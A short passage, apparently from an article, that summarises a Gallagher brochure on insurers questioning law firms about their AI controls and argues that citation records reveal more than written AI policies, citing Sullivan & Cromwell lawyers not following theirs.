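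*AI in the Practice*, a brochure from the insurance broker Gallagher, reports that insurers have begun to ask law firms about their AI controls when they renew their cover. It recommends a written policy that lists approved tools and requires a person to verify all AI-generated work. Sullivan & Cromwell had comprehensive policies, but its lawyers did not follow them. An insurer would learn more from the citation records for a few recent filings than from a written policy.
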